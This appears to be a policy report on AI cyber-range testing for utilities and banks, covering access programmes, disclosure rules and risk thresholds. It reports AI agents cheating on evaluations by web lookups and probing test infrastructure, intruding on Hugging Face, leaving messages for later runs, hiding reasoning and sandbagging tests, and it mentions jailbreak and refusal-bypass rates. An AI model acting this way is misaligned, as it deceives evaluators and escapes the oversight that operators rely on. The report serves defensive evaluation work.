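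The 26.1% may be too low as a measure of ability, because a model that looked up an answer might also have been able to work it out. To find out, evaluators would have to block the shortcut and rerun those tasks.

The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given these instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Both kinds distort scores, but probing the infrastructure is more dangerous because it may lead the model out of the sandbox.

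In OpenAI's incident, most of the agents involved had already got the correct answer by cheating. They had read online that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, and the extra intrusions didn't raise their scores.

Defenders can also learn from a shortcut, because real attackers don't follow the rules of a test. If a model can break into the machine that scores it, it might also be able to break into a company's backup server. Evaluators should exclude the run from the score and investigate it separately as evidence of what the model can do.

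### Faulty ranges and shared discoveries

A fault in the range can make a score too low or too high. If the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks were all impossible, a model that solved half of the other 700 would score only 39%. An unintended foothold raises the score instead. Suppose a model always takes over a network once it is inside, but gets in from the internet only three times in ten. A test that accidentally starts it inside would record a 100% success rate instead of 30%.

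The incidents showed that agents can share information between runs. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents also shared their discoveries, although they were supposed to work separately. This sharing makes the usual statistical formulas unreliable, because they treat each run as independent. If an agent finds a route by luck in one of ten runs and the agents in the other nine copy it, the evaluators record ten successes out of ten, with a 95% interval of 72–100%, even though an agent working alone might succeed only one time in ten. Resetting the range between runs doesn't help if agents leave their messages outside it.

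Live monitoring can also distort results. A monitor that stops every run in which the model probes its surroundings aggressively may stop the most persistent attackers, and the average score of the remaining runs would then be too low. Counting the stopped runs as failures would also lower the score. Evaluators should report how many runs the monitor stopped and how far each had got.

### Checks before and after a run

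An expert who attacks the range before the model does can show that it is solvable and how long a person takes to solve it. The expert may also find a misconfigured router or a leftover password. Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because models given a broken task often look for other ways to finish it. But the expert's success shows only that one route exists, and a model may find others.

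Before the real test begins, Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. They should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A statement of fact may be wrong, as it was in July, and a model that relies on it will then treat any real system it finds as simulated.

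After the test, evaluators need to read the records. AISI searched its 122 runs with software and then had experts analyse them by hand. It has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. Asking the model whether it cheated is not enough, and Zhidongxi reports that reading its reasoning didn't reveal every case either. Evaluators should therefore check the network logs too, and store them where the model can't change them.

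A small sample of records is not enough to rule out shortcuts. If 5% of runs contain one, an evaluator who reads 10 at random has a 60% chance of seeing none. With 60 records, the chance falls to about 5%. Experts can read every record from a range test of 10 or 12 attempts. In larger tests, they should read at least the record of every success, because a false success would inflate the score. They should also use software to search the failures for attempts to leave the range.

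## Who gets the models, the simulation and the results

In a joint simulation, the partners have to give each other things they would normally guard. The AI lab provides a model that will carry out attacks, and the operator provides a realistic copy of its network. The simulation produces a list of ways into that network, which someone then holds.

### Why each is hard to share

The models that labs sell to the public are poorly suited to simulating attacks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its public models block most cyber work, because the skills a security team uses to find and fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of the company's own restrictions, using advanced requests such as getting round a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the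 requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95%. OpenAI acknowledges that people may misuse models with reduced safeguards and that the models themselves may misbehave, but it accepts these extra risks to equip defenders before attackers have similar tools.

An intruder could use a faithful copy of a utility's network to find which machines lead to the pumps. The utility can replace names, addresses and passwords, but if it also disguises the layout, the test becomes less useful. It may also need its suppliers' help, since OT is often ageing equipment that they control. Information could also leak through the lab, which could learn a lot about the network if it monitors the model exploring it. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes security specialists accepting closer monitoring in return for Claude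 without its filters. The utility could avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then rehearse against an attacker several months behind the best.

The findings stay dangerous until somebody fixes the flaws, and repairs are slow. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Repairs take even longer in OT because operators usually can't take it offline just to install a fix.

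### The access programmes

OpenAI set out its approach in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, users who want a more powerful or permissive model must accept stricter vetting and monitoring. Daybreak followed in May, and in August OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, restricts what they may do and requires individual users to log in with a hardware security key.

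Anthropic first gave access to a much smaller group. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which received Mythos Preview in April along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security teams and created three tiers.

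| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply or take part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, responding to incidents, checking patches | Approved individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Also developing and testing attacks, with specialised models | Approved individuals and organisations whose work requires it |
| Anthropic, Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
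| Anthropic, Red Team | Also authorised attacks on networks | Organisations only |
| Anthropic, Specialized | The fewest restrictions | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

With Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of OpenAI's advanced requests. A utility with Blue access could give its blue team an AI assistant, but it would probably need Red access, or a partner that has it, to run the attack. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to work in controlled environments without access to sensitive production systems, so a utility that follows this advice needs a range or a similar environment.

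Organisers can also lose access to a model. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Later that month, Anthropic restored Mythos to selected organisations with the government's permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Anthropic vets members of its Specialized tier together with the US government, so the government has some say over which foreign operators can rehearse against these models. Organisers who depend on one lab should have a second model ready.

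### What the government institutes receive

Government evaluators can get deeper access than any customer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For tests of safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, the reasoning of its monitoring models, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen its safeguards.

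CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It initially thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The two projects show that a lab will share sensitive material with an evaluator it trusts, and that the lab and the evaluator can both benefit, although neither project used a cyber range. AISI's later test of the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy depended on similar cooperation.

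### Utilities and OT suppliers

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large technology and finance companies. Suppliers of operational technology complained in private meetings about being left out, according to four unnamed people cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). One of them said that the people deciding on access "weren't thinking in those terms". The omission was hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a US government advisory had just reported that hackers backed by Iran were disrupting equipment made by Rockwell Automation in several infrastructure sectors.

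CISA, which advises many of these operators, also had to wait for full access to Mythos Preview. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency got it only in June, two months after Glasswing began, and still had no clear guidance from the White House.

Anthropic has since done more for OT. Rockwell, Hitachi, Dragos and Nozomi Networks are among the founding partners of its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also offered models and technical support to more than half of US states and to large operators. The new programme starts with a small group of providers. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's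 plan to protect critical infrastructure*, wrote that it was unclear who would pay for the computing, or how the partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities. A range could help with the testing, because engineers could try fixes on simulated equipment, such as a pump, before applying them to real equipment.

Small utilities remain the hardest to reach. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on a town waterworks would. OpenAI acknowledged in April that many small hospitals and water utilities can't run such models themselves, and planned to reach them through security contractors, sector organisations and programmes supported by CISA. It has also committed $1 billion to Daybreak, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, and infrastructure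 operators can register for access, training and technical help. This may better protect small utilities, but they would still need someone else to build and run a simulation.

### Who should run the range

A government institute, a contractor or national laboratory, or a sector body such as a utilities' association could run the range. The table compares them.

| | Government institute | Contractor or national laboratory | Sector body |
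|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Taxpayers pay, and budgets can shrink | The client pays a contractor, while public money supports a laboratory | Members share the bill |
| Independence | Sells neither models nor defences, but needs the labs' cooperation | A contractor may want repeat business from a lab | Independent of labs, but may protect its members |
| Confidentiality | Can handle unreleased models, though operators may not want government to see their weaknesses | A contract sets the rules | Members may trust it, but some compete with each other |
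| Reuse | Good for comparing models, weaker for individual operators | Good if the client allows it | Good where members use similar equipment |

AISI is the clearest example of a government institute that runs cyber ranges. It has published results that embarrassed the labs, such as its findings on cheating. But its ranges simulate the networks of fictional companies, so a utility can't use them to check its own firewall rules.

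National laboratories have equipment that institutes and AI companies often lack, such as the model water plant at PNNL. They can also share a facility among many users. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, a platform for utilities, vendors and research institutions. Users upload an AI model meant for work such as grid planning, and Mjölnir measures how easily an attacker could manipulate it or extract private data. The tests are comparable, so a utility can see which of two models is more robust and by how much. Mjölnir tests AI as a target rather than running AI attackers against a network, but a shared range could use the same arrangement.

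No sector body appears to run a range with AI attackers yet, but the closest candidates already do related work. The American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, has a programme that assesses its members' office and OT security, according to S&P Global.

The financial case for a sector body is strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a realistic range costs $2 million to build and $40,000 to adapt for another utility. If 50 utilities each built their own, they would spend $100 million in total, compared with $4 million, or $80,000 each, if they shared one design and adapted it 50 times. The saving depends on how similar the utilities are. A shared design is also a more valuable target for thieves, who could use it to practise attacks on all 50.

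The best arrangement for utilities is probably for the sector body to own the shared design, a national laboratory to host it and connect the physical equipment, and a government institute to choose the attacking models and score the runs. Then neither the AI lab nor the utility would assess its own performance. US funding for this is uncertain. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had proposed further cuts to CISA.

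### The open letter of August 2026

In August 2026, 116 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Visa, published an open letter on AI-enabled attacks. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that such attacks will become far more widespread within months and makes requests of four groups.

Every organisation, including the operators, should fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check the repairs without disrupting essential services. Operators that can't patch a system should protect it another way and verify that the protection works. Security vendors should continuously test defences against the most capable models and share playbooks they have tested. Governments should pay to defend essential services that lack staff or money, and widen trusted access, especially for infrastructure operators' suppliers. AI labs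 should provide model access, significant funding, training and hands-on help, and invest in authorised testing and private disclosure of flaws.

Several of these requests would be hard to meet without joint simulations, though the signatories don't explicitly call for them. A vendor can't honestly call a playbook tested unless someone has tried it against an attack. The signatories also propose that vendors measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work, and simulations can measure the last two.

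IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) collects security practitioners' criticisms of the letter. Wolfgang Goerlich pointed out that no hospital or water utility had signed it. Summer Craze Fowler argued that access to models won't help operators who lack staff who know how to use them, and called for trained defenders and subsidised tools. IANS also notes that the signatories pledged no money in the letter. These are fair criticisms of the letter but less fair as criticisms of the labs, which have committed money elsewhere.

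### Selling both the attacker and the defence

A lab in a joint simulation may supply the attacking model and also sell the defence. Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out, and sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that lets security companies build OpenAI's cyber models into their products and paid services. An alarming result on a range could therefore help a lab's sales. But a lab also has a reason to play down results that suggest its model is too dangerous to release, so outsiders can't correct for these incentives by assuming that every lab exaggerates.

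Neither company appears to have answered this objection directly, but both have defended their programmes in general terms. OpenAI argues that attackers won't wait and that similar capabilities will spread anyway, so the best protection is to equip trusted defenders first. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. AISI's estimate of how closely open-weight models trail closed ones supports both companies' view that these capabilities will spread.

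Their argument is a good reason to give defenders the models, but it doesn't justify letting a lab design the test, score it and decide what to publish. Anthropic has itself suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing. When it launched its wider infrastructure effort in October, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, which a company that only wanted to advertise would not say.

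### Analysis: what to publish, share or withhold

The following division is a proposal, and no lab or government is known to have adopted it.

| Publish | Share in confidence | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, safeguards and token budget | Full attack records, with the operator and evaluator | Working attacks on unpatched flaws |
| Number of runs and success rate | Details of a flaw, with the vendor that can fix it | The operator's network plan and passwords |
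| Which security controls were on, and whether anyone was defending | Warning signs and temporary protections, with similar operators | Methods for getting round a model's safeguards |
| Times to detect, decide and contain | The operator's revised playbook, with its regulator | The solution to a range that evaluators still use |
| Who paid, and who sells a related product | | |

Suppose a model reaches the pumps in 7 of 10 runs on a copy of a water utility's network, because a supplier's controller has a weak maintenance login. After a repair, the model reaches them in 1 of 10. The partners could publish both results without naming the utility or the controller. The supplier would receive the technical details, but only the small group making the repair would need the working attack. Other utilities with the same controller would learn how to restrict the login until a patch arrives.

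Even a success rate can help criminals if they can guess which utility it describes. The sector body could therefore combine the results of at least five utilities before publishing them. This would lose some detail, but researchers could still see whether attackers were getting further than the year before.

Partners should settle these rules before the first run, when nobody knows who will look bad. The operator should be able to remove details that identify it, and the vendor should get time to fix a flaw. But no operator, vendor or lab should be able to suppress the attacks' success rate. Otherwise the public would mainly see the simulations that went well.

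The partners should also set a date to review withheld findings, which may otherwise stay secret long after the danger has passed. For ordinary software, they might release the details some weeks after a patch. For OT that an operator can repair only during a yearly shutdown, they should check on the review date whether the flaw has been fixed, and keep the details secret for longer if it hasn't.

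In the meantime, the partners can prove that a finding exists without revealing it. For many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, Anthropic did this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can practically work out a long, unpredictable text from its hash, but once the partners release the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text hasn't changed. If a finding is short enough to guess, the partners should add a long random string before calculating the hash, because an attacker could otherwise hash likely descriptions until one matched.

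## Turning results into risk signals and decisions

An organisation can receive the right results in confidence and still do nothing with them. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy are alarming, for example, but nobody has to act on them just because they happened. The partners in a joint simulation can guard against this by agreeing on risk signals and decision points beforehand. A risk signal is a measured result that changes somebody's estimate of the danger once it crosses a set threshold. A decision point is a choice that a named person has agreed to make when that happens.

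### From a 30-minute gap to a standing order

A usable signal needs a measure, a threshold, a statement of uncertainty, an owner, an agreed action and an expiry date. The electricity company whose playbook led it to isolate its OT network 30 minutes too late could fill these in as follows. The results are invented.

| Part | The electricity company's version |
|---|---|
| Measure | Number of runs, out of 20, in which the model reaches the gateway before staff isolate the OT network |
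| Threshold | More than 2 of 20 |
| Result and uncertainty | 18 of 20, with a 95% interval of 70–97% |
| Owner | The director of operations |
| Agreed action | Authorise the duty engineer, in writing, to isolate the OT network after a 20-minute check |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, or the release of a much faster model if that comes first |

The company counts late isolations because an average time can hide the fastest attacks. It sets the threshold before the test so that nobody can decide afterwards that 18 of 20 is tolerable. The written order should state which alerts justify isolation and who may reconnect the network. It should also include a promise that managers won't punish an engineer for a reasonable false alarm, because otherwise engineers will ring their managers first to protect themselves and the 80-minute delay will return.

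Suppose the company repeats the test under the new order and isolates too late in 4 of 20 runs. This is a large improvement but still misses the threshold, so the director also has to approve the extra login barrier in front of the gateway. Even 2 late isolations in 20 runs would be compatible with a long-run failure rate of 3–30%. To get the upper end below 10%, the company would need 35 runs with no late isolations.

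The expiry date depends on how quickly attackers get faster. Under the new order, the engineer typically isolates the network after 60 minutes and the attacker arrives after 90, so an attacker 1.5 times as fast would eliminate the 30-minute margin. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI launched the two models about two and a half months apart, going by the launch date that Constantin gives. This is one comparison on one range, and the difference on the company's own network might be smaller, but it suggests that a yearly retest is much too infrequent.

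### Five attempts at 30%

A threshold also has to specify how many attempts it covers. If a model has a 30% chance of taking over a network in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If a government warned hospitals once the success rate passed 50%, this model would trigger a warning when measured over five attempts but not over one. In its comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and reported the average success rate. Counting a task as solved if at least one of the five attempts succeeded would have produced higher figures from the same runs.

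The 83% figure is correct only if the attempts are independent, and several things can make them dependent. In each case below, the first attempt has a 30% chance of success.

| What links the attempts | Chance of at least one success in five |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% |
| The model succeeds every time on 30% of networks and never on the rest | 30% |
| The model succeeds 60% of the time on half of networks and never on the rest | 49% |
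| After each failure, there is a 50% chance that defenders shut the attacker out for good | 46% |
| The attacker learns from each failure, and its chance rises by 10 percentage points each time | 97% |

The 30% may be wrong. If it comes from 3 successes in 10 runs, the long-run success rate could plausibly be from 11% to 60%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts between 44% and 99%.

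Organisers can avoid much of this guesswork by testing the whole campaign. They would let the model attack a defended range five times without resetting it, so that the attacker and the defenders could learn from each failure. They would then reset the range and repeat all five attempts. This costs five times as much per result, but it measures whether a persistent attacker eventually gets in, which is what a hospital wants to know.

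### How quickly a result goes out of date

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task the best models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). If the best models today could complete tasks that take an expert two hours, the best models a year later could complete tasks that take an expert nearly 12 hours.

A company can use the same formula to set an expiry date:

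months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(length of the barrier ÷ length models can manage)

Suppose an expert would need eight hours to get past the company's new login barrier, and the best models can complete two-hour tasks. That task length would have to double twice, which would take 9.4 months at the faster rate or 16 months at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling. The company should plan for the shorter period and retest well before it ends, because AISI defines task length by an 80% success rate, and an attacker may accept a much lower one.

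Progress on a particular network can also be far more abrupt than the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra, from early September, solved it in every completed run. A company that tested its network with Sol in July and scheduled its next test for the following summer could have been relying on a misleading result by September. Besides an expiry date, a test result therefore needs a condition that ends its validity early, such as a new model doing much better on a public range.

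### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

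Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so OpenAI's staff have to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. Their judgement matters a great deal, because Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while OpenAI decided that the model was Critical.

OpenAI issued its first warning on 7 August 2026. After a few days of tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and promised to recommend security controls to outside testers.

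After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI had already paused some training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept larger runs for future versions on hold for longer. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained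 full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

This evidence mostly concerns the first condition. The best evidence for the second came three months later from Zero Energy, where the models received a goal and no hints. According to Constantin, AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are Critical. The support is only partial because the misconfigured router in effect gave the models a foothold, so they didn't carry out the whole attack from outside.

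### What the rating changed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, so a Critical rating does not prevent a model's release. But OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak Blue.

For everyone else, OpenAI relied on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past safeguards, just as they do with networks. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, somebody who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice, other systems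 also check the conversation, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

The safeguards also produce false alarms. OpenAI warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence and long-running agent tasks. A user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review a paused action, but if software is connected directly to the model, the task stops. A utility whose blue team connects to Astra directly could therefore lose its AI defender in the middle of an attack. Its playbook should name a replacement, and the company should practise switching to it.

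A less visible problem is that a model may deliberately underperform on the tests behind its rating. OpenAI reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could also underperform in an evaluation without detection when OpenAI instructed it to. A model that did this without being told to could stay below a capability threshold that it was able to cross. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, evaluators should treat a low score from such a model as weaker evidence than a high one, because hiding an ability is easier than faking a working attack.

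OpenAI acted on its signal. It tightened its security 25 days before it was confident that the model was Critical, and accepted delays to parts of Astra's development and release. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. It released the model two days after announcing the rating, which left outsiders little time to object.

The threshold can't distinguish between the two Astra models either. Both count as Critical, although GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over a third of the time and for less than half the cost. OpenAI could capture such differences between models at the same level by adding a numerical threshold for speed or cost per solve.

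### The NCSC's response to Zero Energy

On 1 December, the day AISI published its results, Peter Haigh wrote for the NCSC that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, an article on a trade site, reports that the NCSC considered any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier to be probably out of date. An organisation that had accepted a weakness as manageable might therefore need to reconsider that decision.

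Its first priority was internet-connected equipment. Organisations should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, put many of the remaining systems behind a login or a private network, and install security updates "within hours (rather than days)". The second was old systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor. Organisations should plan to replace or remove them, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside. The third was to protect the rest of the network with stronger logins, tested backups and rehearsed incident response.

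Keeping a model out matters more if it can take over a hardened network from the inside, so it makes sense to put internet-facing equipment first, even though the Zero Energy test measured break-ins from outside least well. The advice also fits the attacks the NCSC had seen since September, some of which hit internet-facing services.

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. It was most concerned about those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed certification, or the Cyber Assessment Framework for essential services. It expected such attacks to be detectable, and cautioned against reading the results as proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

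However, the response was incomplete as a signal. AISI and the NCSC don't appear to have announced beforehand what result would trigger new advice, and the NCSC addressed every organisation, so no particular person had to act. Each organisation has to choose its own trigger and decide who must act on it. KBY Technologies suggests measuring how long after release a supplier's update is installed on internet-facing systems. A hospital could set the threshold at 24 hours and make its head of IT responsible. If an update took longer, the hospital would put the system behind a private network until the update was installed. It would also have to count the updates that broke something, since installing them within hours leaves less time for testing.

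### The open-weight lag as warning time

Today's strongest models are closed, so their developers can monitor users and withdraw access. This gives defenders some time to prepare before attackers can download a comparable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated this time at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An operator that needs eight months to replace a vulnerable system might have finished in time under the old estimate, but not under the new one.

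The lag varies from 4 to 7 months partly because the tests differ. On short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the multi-step ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The longer lag is more relevant to a utility that fears a long attack campaign, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

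The warning time starts when a lab releases the closed model, although defenders may not learn what it can do until much later. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open-weight model between early January and early April 2027. The NCSC likewise expects comparable open models during 2027. AISI didn't publish the Zero Energy results until 1 December. A company that began preparing that day would have had one to four months, while one that acted on OpenAI's uncertain warning of 7 August would have had five to eight.

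A company can compare this period with the time each repair takes. The electricity company can authorise its duty engineer within a week, well within this period. But if it can replace the gateway only during a shutdown next summer, it needs temporary protection from January, such as disconnecting the gateway whenever maintenance staff aren't using it.

Capabilities may also become much cheaper when they reach open-weight models. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Some attackers won't wait for open-weight models, because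 they can use stolen access to closed models or get round their safeguards. Defenders therefore can't count on more warning time than the lag between closed and open-weight models.

### Banks that share a weakness

Financial supervisors need a measure that covers many firms together, because banks depend on long chains of shared software and suppliers. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 5% chance of losing its payment system to an attack in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail is about 1 in 390. If all 20 banks rely on one supplier, and an attacker can reach them only through it, there is a 5% chance that they all fail together. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so a supervisor who just added up the banks' own risk estimates would miss the difference.

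A supervisor could therefore base its threshold on shared weaknesses. For example, if simulated attacks on three banks succeeded through the same supplier within a quarter, the supervisor would warn the other banks in confidence, ask the supplier to fix the weakness and have the fix retested, and ask the banks to rehearse making payments without that supplier. The agreed action has to set the order in which banks disconnect, because if all 20 cut off the supplier on the same morning, they would cause the outage they were trying to prevent. The G7's planned exercises could test such an arrangement across borders.

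The main difficulty is that banks choose how hard to test themselves. If a bad result leads to more supervision, a bank has a reason to use an older model, a small token budget or an unrealistically tidy copy of its network. The supervisor would have to specify the attacking model and the budget, and send someone to check the range. The supervisor could also be more lenient when a bank finds and reports its own weaknesses than when an outsider finds them.

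### Putting the results into a risk model

Risk managers often combine such figures into an expected annual loss. For the electricity company, the model could be:

expected annual loss = serious attempts per year × chance of a foothold × chance that the attacker reaches the gateway first × loss per successful attack

Suppose the company expects 10 serious attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of gaining a foothold. On the range, the attacker reached the gateway first in 90% of runs under the old playbook, and the company estimates that a successful attack would cause £20 million in damage. The expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × 0.9 × £20 million, or an average of £3.6 million a year. If the attempts are independent, the company would lose nothing in about five years out of six, and at least £20 million in about one year out of six.

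The company should then vary one input at a time to see which matters most.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 2 to 50 | £0.7 million to £18 million |
| Chance of a foothold | 2% | 0.5% to 8% | £0.9 million to £14.4 million |
| Chance that the attacker reaches the gateway first | 90% | 70% to 97% | £2.8 million to £3.9 million |
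| Loss per successful attack | £20 million | £5 million to £80 million | £0.9 million to £14.4 million |

The range test supplied only the third input, which adds the least uncertainty to the estimate of total loss, so running the attack another 100 times would barely improve that estimate. The company would learn more by asking its national cyber agency how often attackers target similar firms, or by testing how easily an attacker could get a foothold from the internet.

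Even so, the company may already know enough to decide. The new order reduces the chance that the attacker gets there first from 90% to 20%, which lowers the expected loss by £2.8 million a year. Its false alarms cause about 12 hours of manual operation a year, which cost £120,000 at an assumed £10,000 an hour. With the other inputs at their best guesses, the order is worth having if the company faces at least one serious attempt every 28 months. Even the lowest estimate in the table, two attempts a year, is well above that. The order costs more than it saves only if several inputs are near the bottom of their ranges at once.

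The inputs to such models can rise together, because a better and cheaper AI model encourages more attackers to try and also helps each of them get in. Varying one input at a time misses this. If both the number of attempts and the chance of a foothold doubled, the expected loss would quadruple to £14.4 million, so the company should also calculate a few combined scenarios like this one. An average can also make a disaster look acceptable, so a utility might set a separate limit on the chance of any attack that cuts off a hospital's power, whatever the expected loss.

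### False alarms and missed warnings

Every threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose evaluators want to flag models that can take over a certain network 30% of the time, but not models that succeed only 5% of the time, and they give each model ten attempts.

| Alarm after | More dangerous model triggers it | Less dangerous model triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more successes | 97% | 40% |
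| 2 or more successes | 85% | 9% |
| 3 or more successes | 62% | 1% |

The best row to use depends on the action it would trigger. If the action is cheap and easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring or another 30 test runs, one success should be enough. If the action would delay a release by months or cut off a service, the evaluators might require three successes or wait for the longer test. Similarly, OpenAI restricted work on Astra while the evidence was uncertain and imposed lasting limits on access once it was confident.

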